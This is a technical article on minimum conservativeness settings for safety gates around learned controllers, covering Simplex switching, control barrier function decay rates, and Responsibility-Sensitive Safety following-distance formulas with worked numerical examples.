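# Minimum conservativeness settings for safety gates around learned controllers

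## What a safety gate is and what a conservativeness floor limits

A safety gate sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It checks each action the controller proposes, then passes it on, corrects it or replaces it. Engineers use gates on cars, aircraft, spacecraft and robots, especially when the controller is learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training, and nobody has proved it safe. A learned controller is usually a neural network. Every gate contains numbers that determine how early it intervenes, such as a distance, a reaction time or a threshold. A conservativeness floor is the least cautious value that such a number may take, whoever or whatever sets it.

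Safety gates are useful because training does not prove that a controller is safe. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, point out that much of what a trained controller does comes from its data and not from a written specification. Data on rare and dangerous situations are expensive to collect, and the reasons for a deep neural network's decisions are hard to determine. Road testing alone is not enough either. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that showing the safety level commonly required of automated driving would take hundreds of millions of miles. A gate gives engineers something smaller to verify. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that engineers can verify a gate without looking inside the controller, and need not repeat the work when the controller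 changes. They also warn that some confidence in the controller itself is still necessary.

### The loop

```
learned controller --> proposed action --> GATE (check) --> applied action --> machine


^


|


fallback controller
```

In each control cycle, the learned controller reads the state of the machine and its surroundings (such as position, speed, and distance to the car ahead) and proposes an action. The gate reads the same state and tests the action against a safety condition. The machine then receives either the proposed action or the gate's replacement.

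The replacement comes from, or at least depends on, a fallback controller, which is a simple, trusted controller or manoeuvre. A car's fallback may be to brake to a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback may be to keep circling. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, observe that the fallback may never run. The gate only has to refuse any action after which the fallback could no longer keep the machine safe. If the fallback works from the starting state, and every accepted action leads to a state from which it still works, then it works from every state the machine reaches.

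Researchers also call the gate a safety filter, a shield or runtime assurance. In *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, Gruber and Althoff add "verified control envelopes" and "sandboxing control" as names for closely related ideas.

### States that break no rule, and states that are safe

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between the constraint set and the safe set. The constraint set holds every state that breaks no rule at that moment. The safe set holds only states from which some available control keeps the system out of danger for all later time. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the wall.

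They work out the boundary for a vehicle that moves in a straight line towards an obstacle and can accelerate or brake by at most one unit. At distance $d$ and speed $v$ it needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop, so it can avoid the obstacle only if

$$h = 2d - v^2 \ge 0.$$

At a distance of 2, the highest safe speed is therefore 2. A vehicle travelling at 2.1 at that distance hasn't broken any rule yet, but it needs a distance of 2.205 to stop, so it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes fully and immediately.

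A single formula describes the largest possible safe set for this toy vehicle, but this is rarely possible for real machines. According to Hsu and colleagues, the standard numerical method for finding that set needs exponentially more computation as state variables are added, and it is generally unusable beyond about six. Most gates therefore use a smaller set that could be computed or proved safe, and they reject some harmless actions as a result. Finding *some* safe set is easy, since a robot that never moves stays in one, but such a robot is of little use.

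### Switching and correcting

The Simplex architecture switches between two complete controllers, the learned one and a fallback. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the gate uses the current state and the proposed action to compute the state one cycle later. If that state is in the safe set, the action passes unchanged; otherwise, the fallback acts instead. One step of look-ahead is enough because the designers choose a safe set that the fallback never leaves. If they can't specify such a set in advance, the gate can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check whether it reaches a known safe condition, such as standstill, without breaking a constraint on the way. Switching is abrupt, and near the boundary the gate may alternate rapidly between the two controllers. This effect, called chatter, wears out actuators and feels jerky to passengers. Designers can reduce it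 by holding the fallback for a minimum time, but if they hold it too long, the learned controller rarely acts.

In each cycle, a correcting gate computes the action closest to the proposal among all those that satisfy the safety condition. This condition often comes from a control barrier function, a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set. The gate limits how fast this function can fall. The limit is loose far from the set's boundary, where most actions pass unchanged, and tightens closer to it, so the correction grows gradually. The method works only if the actuators can always deliver at least one action that meets the condition. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues tested both designs on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 0.3 radians of upright while the incoming command swung between full torque in each direction. The switching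 gate kept the pendulum safe but chattered heavily. The barrier gate removed the chatter, but its safe set was notably smaller than the largest safe set, which they computed numerically.

### Conservativeness, permissiveness and the floor

The vehicle in the obstacle example could use a cruder gate than the Simplex version above. This gate checks only the current state, ten times per unit of time, and brakes fully when $h$ is below a margin $\varepsilon$. The margin is a conservativeness parameter, a number in the gate that determines how early or how strongly it intervenes. At speed 2, the gate brakes when the vehicle is within a distance of 2 of the obstacle if the margin is zero, and within 2.5 if the margin is 1.

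The margin must be above zero because at $h = 0$ the vehicle can only just stop, and the learned controller may accelerate at full power between two checks. Over one interval, that lowers $h$ by $0.4v + 0.02$, which is 0.82 at speed 2. With a smaller margin, the gate can pass an action at one check, and by the next it may be too late to brake. The floor on this margin is therefore 0.82 for speeds up to 2, and it rises to 1.22 if the vehicle may travel at 3. A gate that predicts one cycle ahead with an exact model needs no margin for this purpose. A floor therefore applies to one gate, on one machine, in one operational design domain (the conditions of road, weather, speed and traffic for which its makers designed the system), and changing any of these can change the floor.

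Permissiveness, the opposite of conservativeness, is how much freedom the gate leaves the learned controller. A perfectly permissive gate would override only actions that would immediately take the machine out of the largest safe set. Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing real gates by measures such as how long the fallback spends in control, how much the gate changes the commands, and the volume of the safe set. Gruber and Althoff argue that the size of the safe set matters most. In the pendulum experiment, the gates with the largest safe sets changed the commands least.

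The literature has no standard name for the floor. Authors write of a minimum distance, a margin, a threshold or bounds on a parameter, and a published value may be the minimum that suffices or just the value they used. The pendulum study gives both kinds of value for its barrier gate. Wabersich and colleagues derive that a decay rate of at most 2 satisfies the barrier condition, in a step that ignores the torque limit, and then run the gate at 0.2. Here the floor is an upper bound of 2 on the decay rate, and the normal operating value of 0.2 is ten times more cautious. Even the bound of 2 is only a sufficient condition, since the derivation does not show that a slightly higher rate would fail.

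A floor also differs from a limit on excessive caution, which bounds the same parameter from the other side. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype self-driving cars that could not merge into a moderately busy motorway and took the off-ramp instead. Roboticists call it the "freezing robot" problem when a robot stops making progress because it assumes the worst of everyone around it. Some designers set an explicit limit on caution. For the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, they counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. This criterion limits how early the system intervenes but not how late. If the floor requires more caution than the nuisance limit allows, no setting satisfies both, and the engineers have to change something else, such as the brakes, the length of the control cycle or the top speed.

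### Which way each floor points

Whether a floor is a lower or an upper bound depends on what the parameter measures.

| Gate family | Conservativeness parameter | The gate intervenes later when the parameter is | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) | Assumed response time | smaller | lower bound |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) | Assumed braking of one's own car | larger | upper bound |
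| Barrier functions | Permitted decay rate | larger | upper bound |
| Reachability filters | Threshold on the value function | smaller | lower bound |
| Calibrated filters | Tolerated error rate | larger | upper bound |

RSS is a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It calculates minimum distances from assumptions about the cars involved, so its conservativeness floors limit how optimistic those assumptions can be. The rules allow a car a shorter gap if it is assumed to react quickly and brake hard.

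*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing a barrier function's decay rate. A high rate lets the machine approach the boundary fast, and stopping at the last moment may then take more force than the actuators have. A low rate slows the machine even when it is far from danger and keeps it away from obstacles it could safely approach. Hsu and colleagues' safety proof for barrier gates requires a linear decay rate below one divided by the control cycle time, or 20 per second for a 50-millisecond cycle.

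A reachability filter relies on a value function, which gives, for each state, the smallest margin to danger the machine will have from then on if it is steered as well as possible. If the value function is exact, a threshold of zero is enough. Computers only approximate it, so the threshold has to cover the error; Wabersich and colleagues set it to 0.02 in the pendulum example. The error is harder to bound when the approximation comes from a neural network. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) derives the threshold from test samples, using a tolerated rate of safety violations and a confidence level that the user chooses. With this method, the floor on the threshold becomes an upper limit on the tolerated rate.

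Similarly, a calibrated filter gives each action a learned risk score and refuses the action if the score is too high. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) gives the rule for choosing the cut-off from $n$ actions known to be unsafe. For a tolerated error rate $\delta$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest of their scores, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down. With 99 unsafe examples and a tolerated rate of 5%, the cut-off is the fifth-lowest score. Lowering the rate to 1% moves it to the lowest score, which is the lowest cut-off the rule can give with 99 examples. In tests of *AnySafe* (2025), a filter for a robot that sweeps objects about, calibrating at 0.01 instead of 0.1 made the filter act earlier and leave wider margins. If new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the rule keeps the error rate within $\delta$ on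 average over possible calibration sets, but an unlucky set can still give a deployed gate a higher error rate.

### What pushes a parameter past its floor

Engineers have the clearest motive to set a gate below a safe value. A gate that intervenes late gives a smoother ride and wastes less time at junctions, while users react badly to one that intervenes early. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The system's designers deliberately included a setting for low flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection. Documented cases of engineers going below a safe value for comfort or throughput are hard to find, so this concern is based more on incentives than on incident records.

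A learning algorithm can move the parameter without anyone deciding that it should. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) blends the learned action with a safe one and gives the blend a learnable "sharpness". A larger value delays intervention in favour of performance. The design also allows hard triggers that do not depend on the blend. But training that rewards task performance may favour later intervention, and unless the reward also counts the danger, only a bound set outside the training process stops the drift. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adapts the switching threshold during operation and reports fewer unsafe actions than with fixed thresholds. Its guarantee covers the average rate, over time, of actions that its own learned value function rates as unsafe. The guarantee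 can therefore hold even if the threshold was too loose for a while.

An estimator can cause the same harm without any change to the setting. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example runs onto a wet surface and can brake at only 0.8 of the assumed strength. At speed 2 it now needs a distance of 2.5 to stop. A gate still set to its old floor of 0.82 applies the brakes at 2.41, so the vehicle hits the obstacle. Some gates adjust their assumptions by design, for instance by narrowing the range of movements predicted for a pedestrian based on that person's observed behaviour. Hsu and colleagues note that such gates usually lose the guarantee of safety for all later time unless one adds assumptions about human behaviour. Designers can multiply the estimated disturbance by a safety factor greater than one, but Gruber and Althoff find it unclear how to choose a factor that ensures lasting safety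 without making the gate too cautious. They update the model, the fallback controller and the safe set whenever a new measurement contradicts the old model.

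## Floors derived from worst-case stopping distance

The obstacle in the earlier example stands still, but on a road it is usually another moving car, which may brake at any moment. A gate for car-following therefore has to compare the stopping distances of the two cars. The best-known rule of this kind is part of RSS. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) first defined it for a car that follows another in a single lane.

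Emergency braking systems of that period used a simpler test, braking when the time to collision (the gap divided by the difference in speed) fell below one or two seconds. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes a car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. The gap closes by one centimetre per second, so a system with a two-second threshold does nothing until the cars are 2 cm apart. If the car in front brakes then, the car behind has no time to respond. RSS instead bases the gap on what would happen if the car in front braked hard now, which gives about 11 m with the values in the example below.

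### The distance formula

Suppose the car in front, the leader, brakes as hard as it ever will. The car behind, the follower, needs a response time $\rho$ before it starts to brake. In the worst case, it spends this time accelerating at its highest rate $a$. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ as its speed rises from $v_r$ to $v_r + a\rho$.

The follower then brakes at a rate $b_r$, the weakest braking that the gate can count on, and travels another $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$ before it stops. The leader doesn't stop on the spot either. From speed $v_f$, and at a rate $b_f$, the hardest braking that the gate allows for, it still moves forward by $v_f^2/2b_f$. The follower can use that room as well, so the smallest safe gap is

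$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \,\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 s for response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the follower's braking and 8 m/s² for the leader's braking. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the follower covers 6.1 m during the response time and reaches 20.6 m/s. It needs another 53.0 m to stop, while the leader stops within 25 m. The gap must therefore be at least 34.1 m.

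| Input | Value | Change | Effect on the 34.1 m | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.3 s | 0.1 s longer | +3.1 m | lower bound |
| Own acceleration during the response time | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² more | +1.6 m | lower bound |
| Own braking | 4 m/s² | 1 m/s² more | −10.6 m | upper bound |
| Leader's braking | 8 m/s² | 1 m/s² more | +2.8 m | lower bound |

Assuming stronger braking by the follower shortens the gap most. Raising the assumed value from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the gap by more than half, to 16.5 m. At 4 m/s², a response time of 1 s instead of 0.3 s increases the gap to 56.5 m. The algebra is correct in every case, so the safety claim depends on the floors set for the inputs. Suppose the gate assumes 6 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 4. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², a follower 16.5 m behind hits it at nearly 12 m/s (43 km/h).

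Authors also differ on what the value for the follower's own braking means. Hasuo describes it as the hardest *comfortable* braking, whereas Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, treat it as the least that the brakes can deliver. Using comfortable braking leaves a reserve. If a car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and its gate assumes 4 m/s², the guarantee holds until degraded brakes or a slippery road halve the car's braking. If the designer enters the full 8 m/s², the gap falls to 7.6 m with no reserve.

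The leader's braking is harder to bound because the follower cannot know what brakes the other car has. If the leader brakes harder than the assumed value, the proof no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very high assumed value makes the model safer but the driving extremely defensive. In the limit, the gate treats every car ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 59.1 m in the example and makes normal traffic flow impossible. They argue that regulation should set these values, since each is an assumption that road users make about one another. They also accept different values for robotic and human drivers, and for wet roads, ice and snow.

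### Why the rule prevents rear-end collisions

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than $d_{\min}$, and the follower must then carry out a "proper response", which serves as the fallback controller. During the response time, the follower may do anything except accelerate faster than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not start moving. The learned controller may do anything at other times.

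The safety proof applies the earlier argument about fallback controllers to the gap between the follower and the leader. The follower starts with a safe gap, so the gap must become too small before any collision. From the moment it does, the follower makes the proper response. The safe distance is defined so that the follower cannot then hit the leader before it has either regained a safe gap or stopped, at which point the same argument applies again. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error that Thusitha Parakrama, of the parts supplier Mobis, had found in the original derivation and posted on LinkedIn. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since given a machine-checked proof of the rule.

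When several cars are nearby, the gate applies the rule to each one separately and enforces the strictest resulting limit on acceleration. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate away from a tailgater, that requirement could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car ahead, and the gate would have to evaluate all the cars together.

When two cars approach head-on, the gate adds their stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. If both travel at 20 m/s, with the response time, acceleration and braking used earlier for the gate's own car, they need 118 m between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the two cars different braking values because they expect the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder.

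### Collisions while both cars are braking

The formula compares where the two cars stop, which is enough when the follower brakes less hard than the leader. Once their speeds are equal, the leader slows faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the proof needs to check only those two moments. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume within their proof that the follower brakes less hard, and Hasuo calls this assumption "crucial".

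Koopman and colleagues found that a follower with better brakes can hit the leader while both are still moving, even when its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. For example, suppose a follower at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² behind a leader that brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s. The follower has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it doesn't accelerate. It needs 15 m plus 56.25 m to stop and the leader needs 50 m, so the stopping-distance formula gives a gap of 21.25 m.

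During the response time, the gap shrinks by 5.5 m and the leader slows to 18 m/s. The follower is now 12 m/s faster, and its stronger brakes reduce that difference by 4 m/s every second. The speeds are equal after 3 s, when both cars are doing 6 m/s and the gap has shrunk by another 18 m. The follower therefore needs an initial gap of 23.5 m. With the 21.25 m from the formula, it hits the leader about 2.4 s after the leader started to brake, at a closing speed of about 4 m/s.

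In the notation used above, the gap needed up to the moment of equal speed is

$$d_{\text{mid}} = (v_r - v_f)\rho + \tfrac12 (a + b_f)\rho^2 + \frac{\left(v_r - v_f + (a + b_f)\rho\right)^2}{2(b_r - b_f)}$$

The corrected rule takes the larger of $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\text{mid}}$ if the follower brakes harder than the leader and is also faster at the end of the response time. Otherwise, the original formula applies. The correction also matters when both cars start at the same speed. For two cars at 25 m/s, with a follower that brakes at 1 g (9.81 m/s²) and a leader limited to 0.3 g, the original formula allows a gap of zero. Koopman and colleagues obtain 1.4 m for a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 0.3 g.

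Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, confirmed the gap in the original formula but found that Koopman and colleagues' corrected rule lacks a condition. The moment of equal speed matters only if it comes before the cars have stopped, which requires the follower to stop no later than the leader. In their example, the leader drives at 18 m/s and the follower at 15 m/s, and the follower accelerates at 3 m/s² for a response time of 2 s. Their distances correspond to braking at 4 m/s² for the leader and 6 m/s² for the follower. After the response time, the follower is moving at 21 m/s and the leader at 10 m/s, and both stop within another 3.5 s. The equation for equal speeds gives 5.5 s, which would require both cars to be moving in reverse. The corrected rule therefore requires 38.2 m, which is safe but more than the 32.2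 m needed.

A designer can also avoid the problem by always assuming that the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower. In the example with the follower at 30 m/s, this raises the leader's assumed deceleration from 4 to 8 m/s² and the gap from 23.5 m to 46.25 m. The two-part form is the better choice where traffic is dense and the leader's brakes are known to be weak. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical scenarios for testing automated driving, uses a two-part form for its braking boundary, taking the larger of two lower bounds, one of which is calculated at equal speed.

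### Friction, slope, curves and worn brakes

Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake. The friction force is at most $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $N$ is the force pressing the car onto the road. On a level road this limits deceleration to $\mu g$, so the 4 m/s² in the example requires a coefficient of at least 0.41.

Koopman and colleagues describe conditions that reduce this limit. On a descent, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forward, so the maximum braking deceleration at a slope angle $\theta$ falls to $g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$. A road with a friction coefficient of 0.5 allows 4.9 m/s² on the level but only 3.9 m/s² on a 10% descent, slightly below the value in the example. Steering uses the same friction. If the tyres grip equally well in all directions, a car cornering at 3 m/s² on the level part of that road also has 3.9 m/s²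 left for braking, and less if the bend is downhill.

The following car also needs more distance to stop when its brakes are overheated or wet from a puddle, its tyres are cold or worn, or its actuators are damaged. Its stability control may also interact with the brakes in ways that weaken them. The leader may brake harder than assumed. Most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g, but owners fit better brakes and tyres, and some materials have friction coefficients above 1. A strict proof therefore cannot put a limit on the leader's braking without also restricting which tyres cars may use.

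Poor grip lengthens the required gap most when it affects only the follower. If both cars in the 20 m/s example can brake only at 0.3 g, the formula gives 10.2 m, because the leader also takes a long way to stop. If only the follower is limited to 0.3 g and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower needs 53.2 m. Koopman and colleagues describe how this can happen on a single stretch of snowy road, where the leader brakes on a cleared wheel track while the follower's tyres, slightly to one side, are on ice. Even a good estimate of average friction would not show this difference.

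### One worst case for all roads, or many small ones

A designer could protect against all this by using the worst value for every input. Koopman and colleagues calculated the resulting gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 0.3 g. Some of their results, in metres, show how quickly the gap grows.

| Leader brakes at no more than | Follower can count on 0.05 g | 0.1 g | 0.3 g | 0.6 g |
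|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 621.0 | 263.8 | 25.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 g | 681.7 | 324.5 | 86.4 | 26.9 |
| 1.0 g | 695.3 | 338.2 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| no limit | 727.2 | 370.0 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

A single setting for all roads would have to assume ice, so the car would keep a gap of about 700 m on a dry motorway. Other drivers would not tolerate this, and nobody would want such a car. Even that gap would not always be enough. Koopman and colleagues describe a valley with icy lower slopes, where the lead car slides down, up the far side and back, and collides with the following car at the bottom.

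They also decided against using probability distributions in the formula, because the result would no longer be a proof. They thought that choosing a "worst" value that holds only most of the time would merely hide the problem. Instead, they divide the operational design domain into many small, strictly bounded parts called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry road and another steep, icy road. Each has its own limits on friction, slope and braking, and the designers prove that the gap is safe for the worst case within those limits. The gate then switches between sets of floors as conditions change. In a micro-ODD where the follower can count on braking at 0.6 g and no leader brakes harder than 1 g, a gap of 40.5 m is enough.

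Splitting a micro-ODD further is worthwhile only if it shortens the gap in some common situation and the car can tell the two conditions apart. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car might test its own brakes from time to time. Engineers can also test each micro-ODD on a track by driving the calculated worst case at its limits. Rare conditions can share one broad, cautious micro-ODD so that engineers can concentrate on ordinary roads. If the car is outside every micro-ODD, it falls back on a defensive behaviour such as stopping.

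The proof that the gap is safe now depends on the car picking the right micro-ODD, so the remaining risk is that it picks the wrong one. Suppose the car keeps a gap of 40.5 m on the assumption that it can brake at 0.6 g, but the road allows only 0.3 g. If the leader then brakes at 1 g, the car hits it at almost 19 m/s (67 km/h). The chosen micro-ODD must also be right for the whole distance the car needs to stop. A car that starts to brake on dry road at the top of a hill may reach ice halfway down, so it has to switch micro-ODDs before the conditions change, for example ahead of a bridge in near-freezing weather.

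To choose a micro-ODD, Koopman and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that starts from prior beliefs and adjusts them with evidence. Freezing temperatures and recent rain would move the car to a micro-ODD for scattered ice, even if it had not detected any. The car could also use maps and messages from other vehicles to adjust its beliefs without treating them as fact. But Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of these transitions to later work and did not estimate how often the choice would be wrong, though a full safety argument would need that estimate.

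Recognising the road surface in time is hard. Methods that estimate friction from wheel slip and the car's own motion can be accurate, but they describe the surface already under the wheels. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a camera to look ahead instead. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and answers in text, labels the road surface as dry, wet or snow, along with the weather, time of day and lighting. A fixed mapping turns these labels into a friction coefficient and a measure of how far ahead the car can see reliably. The system uses these values to derive RSS limits in which braking and steering share one friction budget, and a conventional controller drives within those limits, updating 20 times per second.

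In simulation, the controller completed every trial in a range of weather and lighting, and did better than a conventional controller and an earlier system that also used a vision-language model. Yang and colleagues removed parts of the adaptation and found that friction and visibility each contributed to the result. The guarantee still depends on the label, because a wrong one could put the braking value on the unsafe side of its floor even if every later formula is correct. The labels cover only the simulator's conditions and snow, which the researchers added by hand, and there is no label for ice. At 25 m/s, the car travels 50 m between labels.

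### Slower brakes, known controllers and network delay

The basic formula assumes that the follower's brakes reach full force at once. Real brakes take time, and passengers prefer a gradual build-up. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues generalise the rule to any braking profile, meaning any prescribed speed over time. A gap is safe if both cars can follow their profiles to a standstill without colliding. They derive the formula for brakes whose force grows steadily to a maximum. From 20 m/s, a car that reaches 4 m/s² after one second of steady build-up needs 59.8 m to stop instead of 50 m. But a false alarm is less dangerous, because gradual braking doesn't jolt the driver or surprise the car behind. They argue that designers can therefore accept more false alarms and miss fewer real dangers. Their formula again subtracts one stopping distance from the other, so it depends on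 the same assumption that the leader brakes harder.

The assumption that the follower accelerates throughout the response time is often too pessimistic. Sidorenko and colleagues show that the gap is still safe if designers replace this assumption with any curve that the follower's real acceleration never exceeds. A curve closer to the real acceleration gives a shorter gap. In the 20 m/s example, a follower that never accelerates during the response time needs 31.0 m instead of 34.1 m. Such a curve is hard to justify from a learned controller's network itself, but a gate can enforce one by capping the acceleration it passes on. Sidorenko and colleagues also include brake lag in the response time, so if the car takes 0.6 s to decide and the brakes take 0.4 s to build up, the response time is 1 s.

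Computing on remote servers adds another delay. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, studied a car that can offload its trajectory planning to a nearby server over a mobile network. In 500 simulation runs, they placed a dummy object in front of the car and measured the car's reaction time. They used the 99th-percentile reaction times, which were 0.319 s with planning on board and 0.450 s with planning on the server. With the other values from the 20 m/s example, the safe gap is 34.7 m with planning on board and 38.8 m with planning on the server.

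The gate normally allows offloading only while the gap leaves room for the longer delay of 0.450 s. If the gap becomes too small for that, the gate checks whether the car could still switch back to its own computer and respond in time. The switch takes 0.054 s, so the combined response time is 0.373 s and the gap must be at least 36.4 m. In the "guarded" range between 36.4 m and 38.8 m, the server keeps planning while the car prepares its local planner to take over. Below 36.4 m, the car switches back and makes the proper response. In simulation, this gate spent less time offloading than a gate without RSS checks, and much less in dangerous situations.

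A value that holds in 99% of cases is not a worst case. Dehler and colleagues calculate that a system running ten times a second would exceed it about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows 0.1 s later and will very likely be on time. Even then, the car may start to brake 0.1 s late, which adds about 3 m to the stopping distance in the example. If delays come in clusters, as they may on a congested network, the next cycle could be late as well. Sidorenko and colleagues are more careful about braking decisions that depend on radio messages. They state that if the car decides to brake within the assumed response time with probability $P$, the gap prevents a collision with at least that probability. A 99% value would then still allow a collision in one emergency out of a hundred.

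Dehler and colleagues also tried the method in eight drives on public roads in Ulm, where a second car deliberately created dangerous situations. They added 0.3 s to the response times to make these situations easier to produce, so the drives test the switching logic but not the values. The guarded state passed without a switch seven times, and the car had its local planner ready six times when the gap became dangerous. The gap went directly from safe to dangerous four times, leaving no time to prepare. In their measurements, an unprepared switch took 0.096 s on average, longer than the 0.054 s in the simulated gate's calculation, which is also an average.

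## Floors derived from invariance, actuator limits and model error

RSS derives its floors from one manoeuvre, straight-line braking. Control barrier functions apply similar reasoning to machines and dangers that have no simple stopping-distance formula, such as a spacecraft that must not point its camera at the sun. Here the main parameter to bound is the decay rate $\alpha$, which limits how fast the machine may use up its safety margin.

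### Why every decay rate looks safe in theory

A barrier gate accepts an action only if

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $h$ is the safety margin (zero at the edge of the safe set) and $\dot h$ is its rate of change. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 per second, a margin of 100 m may shrink by at most 20 m/s and a margin of 10 m by at most 2 m/s. Even if the learned controller always uses the full allowance, the margin follows $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. This is as true of a rate of 200 as of 0.2, so the condition alone sets no floor.

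*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) shows that the right-hand side may use any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at the boundary, and that any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the condition keeps the machine in the safe set. Some earlier barrier methods did not let the margin shrink at all, which is stricter than safety requires. The paper also proves that if some controller can keep the machine inside a closed, bounded safe set, then some function of this kind satisfies the condition throughout the set. This does not guarantee that every such function will work, and the paper's formula for the smallest correction assumes actuators without limits. A floor has to account for actuator limits, the time between checks, and errors in the model and sensors.

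### The bound from the brakes

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at distance $d$, and the designer uses that distance as the margin. The barrier condition then limits the speed to $v \le \alpha d$. If the car follows this limit exactly, it must brake at $\alpha v$, because the limit falls at that rate. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² and the top speed is 20 m/s, $\alpha$ can be at most 4/20, or 0.2 per second.

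| Decay rate (per second) | Distance required at 20 m/s | Braking required | Result with 4 m/s² brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 m | 2 m/s² | car keeps to the limit |
| 0.2 | 100 m | 4 m/s² | car just keeps to the limit |
| 0.4 | 50 m | 8 m/s² | car exceeds the limit, but full braking stops it at the wall |
| 0.5 | 40 m | 10 m/s² | car hits the wall at 8.9 m/s |

The proof fails above 0.2, but the car collides only above 0.4. At the floor, the gate requires 100 m, although the car can stop in 50 m.

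A better barrier function removes this waste. If the speed limit is a curve $\alpha(d)$ instead of a straight line, a car that follows it must brake at $\alpha'(d)\,\alpha(d)$. Keeping this at or below the available braking $b$ gives $\alpha(d) \le \sqrt{2bd}$, which is the stopping-distance curve. *Verification of High-Order Control Barrier Functions by Computing Class K Functions* (2025) derives the same kind of square-root bound for more general systems. With this curve, the gate requires 50 m instead of 100 m at 20 m/s, and 3.1 m instead of 25 m at 5 m/s. However, these shorter distances leave no reserve if the brakes are weaker than assumed. If they deliver only 2 m/s², a car that starts braking from 20 m/s at 100 m still stops just in time, but one that starts at 50 m hits the wall at 14 m/s.

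With the margin $h = d - v^2/2b$, full braking keeps $h$ constant, so the car can meet the barrier condition at any positive $\alpha$. The brakes no longer limit $\alpha$, but $\alpha$ still determines how early the gate intervenes. To hold 20 m/s, the car must be at least 70 m from the wall if $\alpha$ is 1 per second, and at least 150 m if $\alpha$ is 0.2 per second.

*SC3BF* (2026) uses this idea for moving obstacles. Inside the safe set, the barrier condition never requires $h$ to increase, so it is enough to show that some combination of acceleration and steering keeps $h$ from falling. The proof sets each input to its limit and compares the resulting increase in $h$ with the change that occurs without input. This gives a condition on two parameters that shape the barrier. When that condition holds, any $\alpha$ works, so the floor applies to the shape of the safe set rather than the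 decay rate.

Such floors can be very strict because they must hold in the worst state. *SCET-CBF* (2026) considers a steered vehicle that meets one obstacle moving at constant velocity, and derives a limit of 0.06 m/s² on the braking its barrier may assume. The figures in the proof imply that the vehicle can accelerate or brake at about 5 m/s², but changing speed barely affects the approach when the vehicle is heading almost at right angles to the obstacle. At the lowest speed covered, 0.2 m/s, steering has little effect either. The paper sets the gate to 0.055 m/s², just below the limit.

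### The margin for checking at intervals

The barrier condition assumes that the gate checks continuously. Suppose it checks the car only every 0.1 s, and the learned controller may accelerate at 2 m/s² in between. From 20 m/s, the car travels 2.01 m before the next check and gains 0.2 m/s, which requires another metre at a decay rate of 0.2. The gate must therefore add about 3 m to the 100 m. This is the same calculation as for the response time in RSS.

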